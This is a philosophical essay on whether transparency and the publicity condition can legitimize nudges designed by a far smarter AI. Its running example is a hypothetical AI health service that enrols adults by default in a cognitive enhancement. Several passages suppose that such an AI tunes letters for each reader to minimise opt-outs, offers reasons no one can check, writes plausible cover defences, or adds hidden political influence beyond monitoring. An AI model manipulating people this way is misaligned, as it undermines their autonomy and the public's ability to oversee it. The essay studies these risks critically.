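# Whether transparency can legitimize nudges from a far smarter choice architect

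## Nudges, defaults and the case of a far smarter designer

A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or much changing what it costs. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the word into public policy with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Governments have since tried nudges on pensions, diets, organ donation and tax returns. *Simple nudges that are not so easy* (de Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 135 "behavioural insights" units around the world.

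Critics have long suspected that nudging is a form of manipulation. A common defence is the publicity condition, which requires a designer to be able and willing to defend a nudge openly to the people it affects. Its proponents had in mind human designers who know somewhat more psychology than the people they steer. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would understand people much better than they understand themselves. It isn't obvious that openness would excuse its nudges in the same way.

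The standard example of a nudge is a cafeteria line. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine a director who finds out that the order of the dishes affects what her customers eat. She could use the order she thinks best for them, a random order, or the order that would make them as obese as possible. Putting the fruit before the desserts is a nudge, because the desserts stay on sale at the same price and a customer who wants one only has to walk on. Moving the desserts to another location is a harder case because it adds a second trip, though Thaler and Sunstein would allow that too. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) use the term "choice architect" for a person who, like the director, creates the setting in which others choose. Schmidt and Engelen (2020) explain in *The ethics of nudging* that plain information, fines and payments don't count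 as nudges on the usual definition.

The default, the option a person gets by doing nothing, is one of the most widely used nudges. When Thaler and Sunstein wrote, most American workplace pension plans required new employees to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, employees have the same information and options as before, but they are in the plan unless they opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that this change raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%.

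### Why defaults work

If employees were fully rational, the change should have had little effect, at least with so much money at stake. Researchers have three main explanations for why the effect was so large.

The simplest explanation for why people stick with defaults is inertia. Opting out takes time and effort, and people put it off. Thaler and Sunstein suspect that this might be the major reason. People may also read the default as a recommendation, assuming that somebody chose it to suit most employees. And the default can serve as a reference point. Once people see an option as something they already have, they count what they would give up by switching as a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Joining a retirement plan then looks like a cut in take-home pay to an employee who isn't enrolled, while someone already enrolled sees leaving as a cut in retirement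 savings.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all comparing an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average, but the effect varied very widely. Of all 58 results, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect, and two went in the opposite direction. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) also reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies did.

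Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two raters score how much each study's design seemed to involve each of the three explanations. Defaults that looked like recommendations, or like the status quo, had larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against inertia because the studies differed little in how hard it was to opt out. Real policies differ more. Chile, for example, first let people decline organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement. De Ridder and colleagues still consider it uncertain which mechanism makes defaults work.

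Uncertainty about why people keep defaults matters ethically. Someone is doing something close to taking advice if she keeps a default because she trusts whoever set it, but not if she keeps it because she hasn't got around to filling in the form.

### Whether anyone can avoid steering people

Thaler and Sunstein's main argument for nudging is that somebody has to arrange the options. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and an employer has to decide whether to enroll employees who never return the retirement plan form. Leaving them out is also a decision. If every arrangement influences what people choose, the designer may as well pick one that steers them toward good outcomes.

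One alternative to setting a default is to make everyone answer. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is also a design with effects of its own. Forced choice produces more pension enrolment than opting in and less than opting out, and some people would rather not have to choose at all. In an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which Lichtenberg (2016) discusses in *For Your Own Good*, 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% said yes when they had to answer either way. The 79% makes it hard to treat the 42% as what people "really" wanted.

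Critics accept that something will always influence people's choices, but deny that this excuses influencing them on purpose. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue this in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) excerpts at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They grant that unavoidable shaping must be permissible, but write that even where accident would have swayed people just as strongly, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another." A cafeteria director who never thought about the layout has at most been careless, while one who arranges the food to change what people eat is responsible for that change.

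Lichtenberg thinks "imposes" is too strong a word for an influence that people can escape. She adds that even if such influence is bad in itself, its benefits may outweigh that, and that the alternative to a public-spirited designer is often a snack company pursuing its own interests. Pedersen (2022) argues in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* that since choice architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they contribute to.

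*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) presents the version of the dispute most relevant to a superintelligence. It compares two cafeteria managers. Carolyn can predict the effects of every possible layout, including the current one. Naïve Bill is a week into his training and understands only one trick. Bill could leave the cafeteria alone, so his customers have a fair complaint if he tries the trick on them. Carolyn can't leave it alone in the same sense, because she knows what the existing layout will do to people if she keeps it. In a further case, clueless staff set up nearly the same layout as Carolyn's by accident, and James, a new expert manager, sees what it does and happily keeps it. Customers have the same grounds for complaint, if any, against James as against Carolyn. A manager who can predict the effects of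 each layout is accountable for the effects of the one she picks, but she isn't at fault merely for picking one.

A superintelligence would be an extreme version of Carolyn. It would foresee the effects of every available arrangement, so it could never claim that an effect was accidental, and doing nothing would be as deliberate as acting. That seems right, but Ivanković and Moles say their argument leaves open which arrangement is best and what kind of reasons the architect must be able to offer. They also take for granted who the architect is. A cafeteria needs some layout, but Carolyn doesn't have to be the one who chooses it, since the customers could vote.

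### The enrolment example

Suppose an aligned superintelligence, one that aims at what is good for the people it serves, runs a health service. It schedules every adult for a cognitive enhancement, a treatment that improves memory or reasoning in healthy people. Anyone can decline with one sentence. The superintelligence sends everyone a notice explaining that they are enrolled by default so that more people will take a treatment that will benefit them.

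In this example, eight in ten adults stay enrolled under the default, and four in ten would have signed up without it. If the default deters nobody who would otherwise have joined, then four in ten get the treatment either way, two in ten go without it either way, and the default determines whether the other four in ten get it. These figures are invented but plausible. The 40-point gap is well above the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, but it is close to the 37 points in the pension study and equal to the gap between opting in and opting out in the organ donation experiment.

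The case assumes an aligned designer because it would otherwise be too easy. We can object to a director who arranges the food to make people obese, or to a superintelligence that enrols people for its own ends, without a theory of nudging.

Once bad motives are ruled out, three easily confused questions remain. The first is whether the nudge does people good, which depends on whether the treatment works and whether the four in ten are better off for having it. The second is whether their choice is still their own, which depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers dispute that. The third is whether the designer had the right to steer them, even if it steered them well. Such a right is usually called legitimacy. In their survey, Schmidt and Engelen similarly separate a policy's benefits, a person's authorship of her own choices, and her freedom from domination (roughly, from living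 under someone else's unchecked power).

Whether a default benefits people, whether they stay enrolled for their own reasons, and whether the system had authority to enrol them are separate questions. A man who never opened the notice may enjoy decades of better memory without having decided anything. A woman may read the notice, think about it for a month and stay enrolled for reasons she would defend, even if nobody ever gave the system authority to enrol her. An elected parliament might approve the scheme for a treatment that turns out to do nothing.

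### What "far smarter" adds

Human choice architects also know things that the people they steer don't, so "far smarter" needs a more precise definition. The gap in ability consists of three advantages, and a designer could have any one of them without the others.

The most direct is better prediction of each person. Carolyn knows roughly how a new layout will shift her customers' choices as a group, but she can't predict what the angry man at the counter will put on his tray. Ivanković and Moles compare her to a casino designer, who can arrange for most gamblers to leave poorer without knowing whether a particular gambler will pull the lever. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that choice architects often misjudge even the size of a default effect across a group. A superintelligence might be able to identify in advance most of the four in ten people whose enrolment depends on the default,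 and setting the default for them would come very close to choosing the outcome.

A superintelligence could also consider millions of combinations of wording, timing, layout and sender, where a human team might try a few versions of a notice. It could pick a different version for each reader and still keep the one-sentence way out in all of them. This weakens two familiar reassurances. Schmidt and Engelen observe that most nudges move only a small share of people, so worries about whether people can resist them rarely apply, but they are describing nudges that humans have designed so far. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that when planners can't measure welfare directly, they might pick the default that the fewest people opt out of, since those who stay are presumably satisfied with it. A good enough designer could find a version of the notice that leads almost nobody to opt out, however good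 or bad the treatment is.

Finally, the designer may have reasons that the person cannot follow. The cafeteria director can explain in one sentence why the fruit comes first, and any customer can check the explanation. An employer can show the arithmetic of a pension. But the case for the enhancement might rest on a model of the brain, or of the next forty years of someone's life, that no human could work through even with full access to it and a patient tutor. The notice could then be entirely true, and a careful reader would still be unable to tell whether the reasons behind it were good.

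## The publicity condition and what it can show

The notice in the enrolment example seems to satisfy the publicity condition easily, because the superintelligence tells everyone what it is doing and why, and would presumably defend the scheme to anyone who asked. How much this proves depends on which version of the condition we apply. Philosophers have used the idea for different purposes since the eighteenth century, and defenders of nudging use one of the less demanding versions.

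### Kant's test for injustice

The publicity condition goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace*, a 1795 essay on how states could end war. In its second appendix, Kant looks for an easy way to tell when a political plan is unjust. He proposes that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "not consistent with publicness", in Jonathan Bennett's 2010 translation. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, including their purpose, such as "I will promise my allies aid and drop the promise when it gets expensive."

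Suppose I can't announce my plan without turning everyone against it. Kant argues that we can predict this opposition without knowing anything about the particular people involved, because the plan threatens all of them with injustice. That injustice is why the plan needs secrecy. For example, a large state that intends to annex a small neighbour dividing its territory has to hide its intention, because otherwise the small states would unite or rival powers would fight over the neighbour.

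The publicity test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish anything. It also allows ordinary secrecy because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), it applies to the maxim and not to every detail of the action. For example, police who must keep the date of a mafia raid secret can still announce that they raid criminal gangs without warning.

But Kant never specifies how general the maxim should be, and almost any plan looks respectable if it is described broadly enough. In the enrolment example, the same act might be described as "I will enrol adults by default in treatments that benefit them" or as "I will send this widower the version that mentions his wife's dementia, because then he won't feel able to decline." The choice architect could publish the first description in any newspaper, but probably couldn't show the second to the widower.

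The philosopher David Luban suggests a revision, which the encyclopedia endorses, that would count failure under publicity as a sign of injustice only if people's reasons for resisting are at least partly justified. If people would opt out merely because a full explanation bored them, that would not be evidence against the treatment. The revision is sensible, but the test is no longer easy to apply because somebody has to judge people's reasons.

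### Why superior power passes the test

Kant warns that a plan that survives publicity may still be unjust, because someone powerful enough doesn't need to hide what he is doing.

Kant's own discussion of rebellion contains an example. Kant thinks a people can't declare, while founding a state, that it will sometimes rebel, since its ruler would then not really be a ruler. But the ruler can declare that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, even if they are convinced that he broke the law first. His power is irresistible, so he loses nothing by announcing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass the publicity test.

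The warning about Kant's ruler, who relies on force, also applies to the superintelligence in the enrolment example, which uses no force and lets anyone leave with one sentence. The warning covers any ability that keeps a plan working after people hear about it, including the ability to predict what people will do.

An announcement exposes an unjust plan only if people recognize the threat, object to it, and act on their objection in large enough numbers to spoil the plan. When a ruler relies on force, only the last step fails, because his subjects understand and hate his policy but can't stop it. The process fails much earlier if a designer can pick the wording that leads to the fewest opt-outs, since people then read an accurate account, find nothing alarming in it, and put off replying.

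The scheme would then survive its announcement whether the treatment was excellent or useless, so its survival isn't evidence of either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think a cafeteria director's nudge is equally likely to be just or unjust, and that 95% of just nudges but only 30% of unjust ones would survive an open announcement. If her nudge survives, our confidence that it is just should rise from 50% to 76% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30)). If another designer's just and unjust nudges both survive 99% of the time, our confidence stays at 50% when one survives.

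The example assumes an aligned designer, so the nudge may still be good, but the people who receive the notice can't infer that from the fact that the scheme withstood publicity.

A defender of Kant can reply that, on the encyclopedia's reading, he has an ideal, rational public in mind, and the reactions of real people are at best a rough guide to what that public would think. Clever wording wouldn't soothe an ideal public, so this answers the objection in principle, but it makes the test much harder to use. We can guess what a rational public would think of a pension default, but working out what it would think of a forty-year forecast of someone's brain would take abilities that only the designer has, so we would end up relying on the designer to tell us the result.

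### Plans that need publicity

Since surviving publicity can't show that a plan is just, Kant adds an affirmative principle that maxims which *need* publicity to achieve their aim agree with both politics and right. He argues that a plan that can succeed only in public must fit an aim the whole public shares, which he takes to be happiness. If the plan works by removing people's distrust, it must also respect their rights, because otherwise people wouldn't trust it. He leaves further development of the principle for another occasion.

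Many nudges fail this test, including defaults that work through inertia. The man who never opened his notice stays enrolled just as he would if the health service had sent him nothing. A text message about tomorrow's appointment passes, because it works only if the patient reads it and sees what it is for.

A default that works as a recommendation falls in between. People have to notice that they are enrolled and believe that somebody had a good reason for enrolling them, but they don't have to know that the designer was counting on this reaction. In principle, the health service could test how much its scheme depends on openness by sending the notice to a random half of the population. If eight in ten stayed enrolled in both halves, the notice would make no difference to enrolment, and the scheme would fail Kant's affirmative test.

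The affirmative principle is also too permissive. A ruler who threatens to execute rebels deters nobody unless they hear about it, but that need for publicity doesn't make his policy any more just. Kant could reply that a threat doesn't work by removing distrust. We might therefore narrow the principle to plans that succeed only because people understand and trust them. That excludes the ruler's threat and keeps the reminder, but it gives little protection against a designer that is very good at winning trust.

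### Rawls's two versions

The American philosopher John Rawls used publicity for another purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. He lets them consider only principles that meet five formal conditions, the third of which is publicity. They must assume that everyone will know all they would know about the principles if they had agreed on them, and that everyone will know that the others know it too. This rules out any principle that works only while people are unaware of it.

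Kant asks whether one actor's plan could survive exposure. Rawls cites Kant's appendix in a footnote, but he asks how the basic principles of a society would work if everybody openly acknowledged them. His condition therefore does not cover anything as small as a default in a health service.

He also expects little from publicity alone. By his account, the five conditions together exclude various forms of egoism but no traditional theory of justice. He relies on a separate condition to restrain the powerful, which is that principles must rank people's conflicting claims. This rules out "to each according to his threat advantage", because principles of justice are meant to avoid settling claims by "force and cunning". A superintelligent choice architect could be extremely cunning and would have little need for force.

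Another of the five conditions is that principles must apply to everyone. Rawls assumes that each person can understand them and use them in deliberation, which puts a rough upper limit on how complex they can be.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, took nearly the opposite view in 1874, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, partly because most people would misapply complicated utilitarian calculations. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. A superintelligence would have a better excuse for Sidgwick's policy than any human elite has had, since its calculations really would be beyond everyone else. On Rawls's view, people's inability to follow such calculations is a reason to reject them as principles of justice,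 however accurate they are.

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, asks for more and distinguishes three levels of publicity. At the first, citizens accept the same principles of justice and know that the others do. At the second, they also hold the same general beliefs in support of those principles, reached by shared methods such as common sense and uncontroversial science. At the third, anyone who wants to can examine the full justification.

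His account of public justification likewise requires a valid argument that is also an "argument addressed to others". It must start from premises those people could reasonably accept, use evidence open to public view, and reach conclusions they could also reasonably accept.

Rawls applies the publicity condition strictly. He rejects principles of justice that distribute welfare, because citizens can't measure one another's welfare accurately enough to see whether their institutions comply. A superintelligence that could measure everyone's welfare precisely wouldn't solve this problem, since citizens still couldn't check its measurements.

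The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought such demands excessive. In wartime Britain everyone was supposed to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Cohen thought justice required only a good-faith effort. The encyclopedia suggests that Rawls's side could reply that we can tolerate standards people can't check when the burden on each person is small compared with the benefits, but not when it is large. It would be hard to call a lasting change to someone's brain a small burden.

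### Thaler and Sunstein's rule for officials

In *Nudge* (2008, revised 2021), Thaler and Sunstein borrow the name "publicity principle" from Rawls for the rule that a government shouldn't select a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, reproduce the two reasons the 2008 edition gives. The practical reason is that a government with an indefensible policy risks serious embarrassment if the policy and its grounds come out. The second reason is that a government that adopts such a policy fails to respect its citizens, because it treats them as tools, much as a liar does.

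The first reason applies only if embarrassment can hurt the designer. An embarrassed minister may lose the next election, but a superintelligence running a health service may not face elections. The second reason applies equally to both.

This rule keeps very little of Rawls's condition. It doesn't require shared premises or mutual knowledge, and it sets no limit on complexity. It doesn't strictly require disclosure either, only readiness to give a defence. Thaler and Sunstein ask for more in particular cases. They think a government shouldn't be secretive about changing the default for organ donation, and that officials who use cleverly worded signs should be happy to reveal their methods and motives.

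Thaler and Sunstein also discuss subliminal advertising, which influences people without their noticing. A government might announce in advance that it will use subliminal messages, say to discourage heavy drinking. It would evidently be able and willing to defend the campaign, but they still tend to think the campaign would be wrong, because this kind of manipulation is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

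That verdict comes from a second requirement, stricter than the publicity principle, that people should be able to notice the influence as it happens. It can't come from the publicity principle, because the announced campaign satisfies that principle.

### Whether a filter is enough

Hansen and Jespersen build their main objection on this example. They argue that being ready to defend a policy is compatible with plain paternalism, and that it isn't enough to protect people from manipulation even by Thaler and Sunstein's own standards. They also find little reassurance in people's freedom to choose otherwise. Policymakers use nudges where people tend not to act on their considered preferences, so they can't assume that people will opt out whenever they should. In the enrolment example, the one-sentence opt-out is little use to someone who doesn't open the notice.

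Hansen and Jespersen think the stricter requirement forbids too much, so they don't simply adopt it. It would rule out smaller plates in cafeterias and the stripes on a Chicago road that make drivers feel they are speeding up before a dangerous curve. They also see a paradox in it. If every arrangement influences people, an architect who knows about the invisible influences must either ignore them and neglect people's welfare, or use them and break the rule.

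The paradox is weaker than it looks, because a cafeteria has to use plates of some size and the manager can put up a sign about them, whereas nobody has to broadcast subliminal messages. Hansen and Jespersen's own solution for influences that are hard to see and hard to avoid is to sort nudges by whether the people affected can recognize them.

Their objection does show that meeting the publicity condition doesn't make a nudge acceptable. Defenders can concede this, as Kant did, and still value the condition as a filter. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in 1861, while defending open voting (quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mill thought publicity does good even when the public judges badly, because people have to work out before they act how they would answer if called to account, and this at least prevents acts that nobody could plausibly defend.

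A cafeteria director who wants her customers as obese as possible and an official who enrolled citizens because the manufacturer had bribed him would both fail the publicity condition. These are some of the worst abuses of nudging, and a rule that stops them and is easy to apply is worth having.

How many nudges the publicity condition rules out depends on who has to defend them. The bribed official is in trouble because he can't think of a good cover story, or fears that nobody will believe it. A superintelligence could write a plausible defence of almost any design, so if it were willing to deceive, the condition would rule out almost nothing. An honest one would have to give the reasons it actually acted on, and the condition would work again. The protection therefore comes mostly from the designer's honesty, which the publicity condition assumes but can't ensure.

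Even among humans, the effect of an audience is uncertain. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that speakers in public have to replace selfish arguments with impartial ones, and may come to believe the impartial ones. But when Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union, he found signs that they appealed to self-interest more in public than in private.

### The enrolment notice on two readings

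The phrase "able to defend it publicly" can mean two things. On a weak reading, the designer must be able and willing to state its case openly. On a strong reading, which is closer to *Political Liberalism*, the designer must be able to make that case from premises the people affected could reasonably accept, using reasoning they can follow.

The enrolment scheme passes the weak reading because the superintelligence has a case for it and summarizes that case in the notice. Nobody has to check whether the treatment works, so the scheme would still pass if the superintelligence had made an honest mistake and the treatment did nothing. On this reading, the condition shows that the superintelligence isn't hiding its purpose, but not that the treatment works or that the superintelligence had any right to enrol anyone.

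The strong reading is harder to meet, because people may be able to follow only part of the defence. They know that they put off paperwork, so they can see why a default raises enrolment. They can also follow a clinical trial in which treated patients remembered more than untreated ones. But they can't follow the long-term forecast if it rests on a model of the brain that they can't understand.

Suppose the trial lasted two years but the change to the brain is permanent. The default can then be justified only by relying on the model, so the scheme fails the strong reading. Any other design, however good, also fails if its justification depends on reasoning that the people it affects cannot follow. The strong reading would in effect limit a superintelligence to nudges that a competent human health service could also have justified.

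Without the default, the health service can still offer the treatment to people who sign up, but the four in ten adults who would have taken it only by default will go without. In a country with 50 million adults that is 20 million people, and if the model is right, all of them may be worse off as a result.

Hardly anyone understands the pharmacology of the pills they take, but other people do and can check it, so Rawls's allowance for uncontroversial science covers such cases. It doesn't obviously cover a result that no human scientist can check.

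The scheme might fail the strong reading for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Someone can understand the whole argument and reject its premise that a better memory makes for a better life, perhaps on religious grounds, or because she is glad that some things fade. Rawls didn't want political power to rest on contested views of the good life. His followers disagree about whether this restriction applies to ordinary policies or only to constitutional essentials, so it is unclear whether it covers a default in a health service.

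If a designer must give reasons people can follow, but its real reasons are too complex, it also has a motive to offer different ones. The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in 2004 that publicity tends to push speakers from profound reasons toward shallow ones that please a wide audience. The superintelligence could choose the simple argument for enrolment that people find most convincing. Even if that argument were true and every reader understood it, it might have played no part in the decision to enrol them.

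## Kinds of transparency and who can detect a nudge

People learn from the enrolment notice that they are in the scheme by default and that the purpose is to get more of them treated. The notice omits why a default should have that effect, what the forecast is based on, and why each person got the particular letter they did. A designer can disclose some of these things without disclosing others, so we need to distinguish kinds of transparency before asking whether transparency can legitimize a nudge.

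### What a notice can disclose

In *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, Bruns and Paunov (2021) reviewed 14 articles on disclosed nudges and categorized what the messages revealed. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists the main components of such messages as the nudge's existence, purpose, mechanism, and source. Some messages also describe the underlying research. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) mentions that a designer could also explain why they chose the nudge over another intervention.

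In the enrolment example, each component would add something like this to the notice:

| Component | What the health service would write |
|---|---|
| Existence | "We have enrolled you by default, and defaults affect what people decide." |
| Aim | "We did this so that more adults take a treatment we expect to benefit them." |
| Mechanism | "Many people put off replying, and many take a default as advice. We expect eight in ten adults to stay enrolled. Four in ten would have signed up." |
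| Source | "The AI system that runs the health service chose the default and wrote this letter." |
| Evidence | "In a two-year trial, treated patients remembered more than untreated ones. Our forecast for later decades comes from a model that no human scientist can check." |
| Rejected designs | "We could have asked everyone to answer yes or no. We also compared three million versions of this letter and sent you the one you were least likely to refuse." |

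The original notice covers the first two rows, the presence of a nudge and its aim. Michaelsen proposes that these are the core facts people need as protection against manipulation. That's reasonable for a human health service, where the rest is fairly easy to guess. With a superintelligence, most of what people couldn't guess is in the last row, and the designer can't fill in that row completely because nobody is going to read three million letters.

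People may not understand a notice they are sent, so Harnischmacher (2026), in *From Silos to Synthesis*, reserves "disclosure" for what the influencer does and "transparency" for what the other person understands as a result. The gap between the two can be large. Michaelsen describes two studies in which about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected. Even when a message pointed it out, just under 60% noticed.

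De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, divide transparency further by whether the designer is willing to disclose a nudge, whether the designer actually discloses it, whether the person can easily notice it, and whether the person actually notices it. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle requires only that the designer be willing to disclose the nudge. The enrolment scheme actually discloses it by sending a notice, but the man who never opened his is still unaware of the nudge.

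### Subliminal carrots

Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal advertising even when a government announces it, yet they approve of rearranging a cafeteria. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens tries to explain the difference. He imagines a campaign against obesity in which research shows that a group with poor diets watches a certain television programme, so the government splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into it.

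Suppose the government announces that it uses subliminal images on television to combat social problems. Bovens says this provides type transparency, because people know what kind of influence is in use. But a viewer still can't tell whether tonight's episode contains any of these images, so she lacks token transparency, which would let her recognize each instance as she meets it. Bovens contrasts this with a cafeteria, where customers can see how the food is arranged.

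He asks only that token transparency be possible in principle, meaning that a watchful person could identify the architect's intention and blow the whistle if the government oversteps its mandate. He doesn't require a sign beside the fruit explaining the psychology, partly because he expects nudges to work better when people are unaware of them. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, agree that labelling every nudge would be absurd, just as governments don't post a reminder of every law wherever it applies. They also quote a version of the condition by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who adds that detecting a nudge must not take unreasonable effort or understanding.

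Bovens has two reasons for his standard. A majority may vote for a government that nudges, but some citizens don't want to be manipulated, and they should be able to unmask each attempt. The standard also keeps a check on the government. Voters who authorize subliminal images of carrots couldn't tell if the government swapped the carrots for advertisements for the incumbent before the next election.

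The enrolment default passes this test. Anyone who opens the notice can see it, and people are reasonably good at spotting defaults without help. In one student sample that Michaelsen cites, 71% noticed a default that the researchers hadn't pointed out.

### Automatic or reflective, transparent or not

Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges by whether they work through automatic processes or reflective thought, and by whether the people they affect can work out what is going on. This gives four groups. A "look right" sign painted on a British street is reflective and transparent. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packs trigger an automatic reaction, but any smoker can see what they are for. Smaller plates also work automatically, and most diners never notice them. A surgeon who quotes survival rates instead of death rates can influence a decision the patient thinks hard about, without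 the patient suspecting that the choice of numbers mattered.

In notes for a panel, Pelle Hansen (2017) revised the definition of transparency to require that people be able to infer the architect, the intention and the means from the intervention itself. He argues that a nudge that meets this standard can't be manipulative, if manipulation means using underhanded or deceptive tactics.

Hansen is most concerned about nudges that influence reflective choices, because we hold people responsible for those choices. If such a nudge is manipulative, the architect steers someone into a choice that she, not the architect, will have to answer for.

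The enrolment default is largely automatic insofar as it catches people who put off replying, and the notice makes it transparent. But the wording of the letter could influence even the woman who thinks for a month before deciding, for instance by putting one true consideration ahead of another. She would know the architect and the intention but couldn't work out how the wording had influenced her, so it would fail Hansen's test. She would still feel that staying enrolled was entirely her own decision.

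Hansen also points out that transparency varies with the competence of the people affected. A psychologist may notice the nudge in a letter that her neighbour takes at face value. A superintelligence could write letters in which neither of them would notice the nudge, so the same technique can move from the transparent group to the non-transparent one just because a better designer is using it.

### How watchful people would have to be

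Bovens never says how much skill his watchful person needs. Ivanković and Engelen try to fill this gap by arguing that detection depends on the technique, how much the nudger publicizes, and how experienced or vigilant the nudged person is.

Transparency also depends on timing. Traffic-light labels on food are visible before they have any effect. A driver who brakes for a pothole painted on the road realizes only afterwards that it was fake, though he may not fall for the same one twice. Ivanković and Engelen think learning this way is not enough for weighty decisions such as buying a house, where falling for a nudge even once is a problem. The same surely applies to a permanent change to someone's brain.

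They consider several ideas of watchfulness. If we allow only nudges that an untrained person would spot in advance, we lose many useful ones. Training everyone to spot every nudge would be exhausting and might not work, because Robin LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found that framing effects tend to persist even among careful thinkers. Relying entirely on expert whistleblowers does too little to let ordinary people run their own lives.

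One proposal would let people ignore nudges whose aims they share and become alert to the others. It requires basic education about biases, a public registry of government nudges, open debate about their aims, and enough experts to warn the public. It also limits the number of nudges, since people can keep track of only so many.

This is a sensible plan for a human government, but much of it would fail against a far smarter designer. Schools can teach people about defaults and framing, but a superintelligence isn't restricted to techniques that psychologists have named. And as Ivanković and Engelen say, a registry works only if the nudges in it take fairly stable forms. If 50 million adults get 50 million different letters, the registry could only list them as something like "personalized letters", which provides only type transparency.

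They also rely on Yashar Saghai's argument, based on cognitive psychology, that people with strong, settled preferences are likely to notice when something pulls them the other way, because it feels slightly off. A designer that could predict this feeling could pick a letter that doesn't cause it. Someone who firmly objects to brain treatments will still notice that she has been enrolled in one, but an undecided reader has no settled preference that would make the letter feel off.

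Public debate about a nudge's aims is least affected when the choice architect is far smarter than the public, because people can argue about whether a health service should be trying to enrol everyone without understanding how any of its letters work.

### A letter with nothing to point at

Even a vague disclosure can help if people can find the nudge by looking. In *Personalized transparency in digital nudging*, Calboli imagines a canteen with a sign saying that the manager has modified the surroundings to make people choose healthy food. The sign doesn't identify the nudge, so visitors may not be able to judge whether, for example, it is pointless to put the salad at eye level when the fries are so much cheaper. But a visitor who looked around for long enough could probably work out that the nudge involved the salad.

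Suppose the undecided reader of the enrolment letter receives it on a Sunday evening, and its tone is warm. To use invented numbers, she has a 10% chance of declining, but the chance would be 30% if the letter were formal, arrived on Monday, or both. The warm tone and the Sunday delivery lower the chance only in combination, so if she asked which feature was steering her, it would be wrong to name either one alone. A superintelligence could combine hundreds of such features, including the order of the paragraphs and the exact hour of delivery, and the effect might depend on all of them together.

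This can happen even when the default is fully visible. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) lists the visibility of the decision, disclosure of the intent and customization as separate features of a default. The enrolment scheme does well on visibility and disclosure, but we learn little from that about what the customization is doing.

De Marco and Douglas draw a distinction that helps compare these letters with subliminal images. They separate facts about the environment (the salad is at eye level), facts about its effects (this makes people more likely to take it), and facts about the nudger (somebody put it there for that reason). A viewer of the carrot programme can't detect any of these by watching. The reader of the letter can see every word of it, show it to her sister, or look up the trial. She also learns from the notice who wrote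 it and why, so she is missing only the facts about its effects on her.

That difference is real, because a letter gives her reasons she can examine and a flash of carrots doesn't. But the letter satisfies only part of what Bovens wanted. People who refuse to be nudged into the treatment have decent protection, because they can see which option is the default and decline it. The check on government is mostly gone, though, because nobody could tell from reading the letter whether the designer had also picked wording that makes readers fonder of the current health minister.

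So the scheme contains two nudges: the default, which meets Bovens's standard, and the individual tuning of the letters, which doesn't. For the purpose of monitoring the designer, the tuning belongs in the same category as the subliminal images.

Good human copywriters also write letters that work for reasons nobody can pin down, but they can't reliably do this for each reader separately, and other copywriters can examine their work with roughly the same skill. A superintelligence's letter might have no human reader of comparable skill.

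### Detection with instruments

When Bovens asks what a viewer could notice, he sets special equipment aside. Otherwise subliminal images might count as detectable in principle, since somebody with a recording could find the carrots by going through it frame by frame. He then considers whether it would be enough for watchdogs with sophisticated equipment to monitor the government. He is confident that such watchdogs exist, but thinks it important that we could also decide to become watchful ourselves.

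The distinction between nudges people can detect with their own eyes and nudges they need equipment to detect is not very principled, though. If every television had a button for stepping through frames, any viewer could check for frames showing carrots, and it would be odd to call those images undetectable. It seems more sensible to ask whether ordinary people can get the equipment, use it, and understand the result in their own case.

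Simple tools would reveal little about the enrolment letters. If neighbours compared theirs, or the health service published an archive of them all, people could see that the letters differ but not which differences matter.

An experiment would do better. The health service could send one standard letter to a random tenth of adults. If 70% of them stayed enrolled, against 80% of those who got tuned letters, the tuning would have raised enrollment by ten percentage points. Anyone can understand that result, and publishing it would restore part of the check on government. But a particular reader still couldn't learn whether the tuning had changed her decision, and the extra fondness for the minister would go unnoticed unless somebody thought to ask about it.

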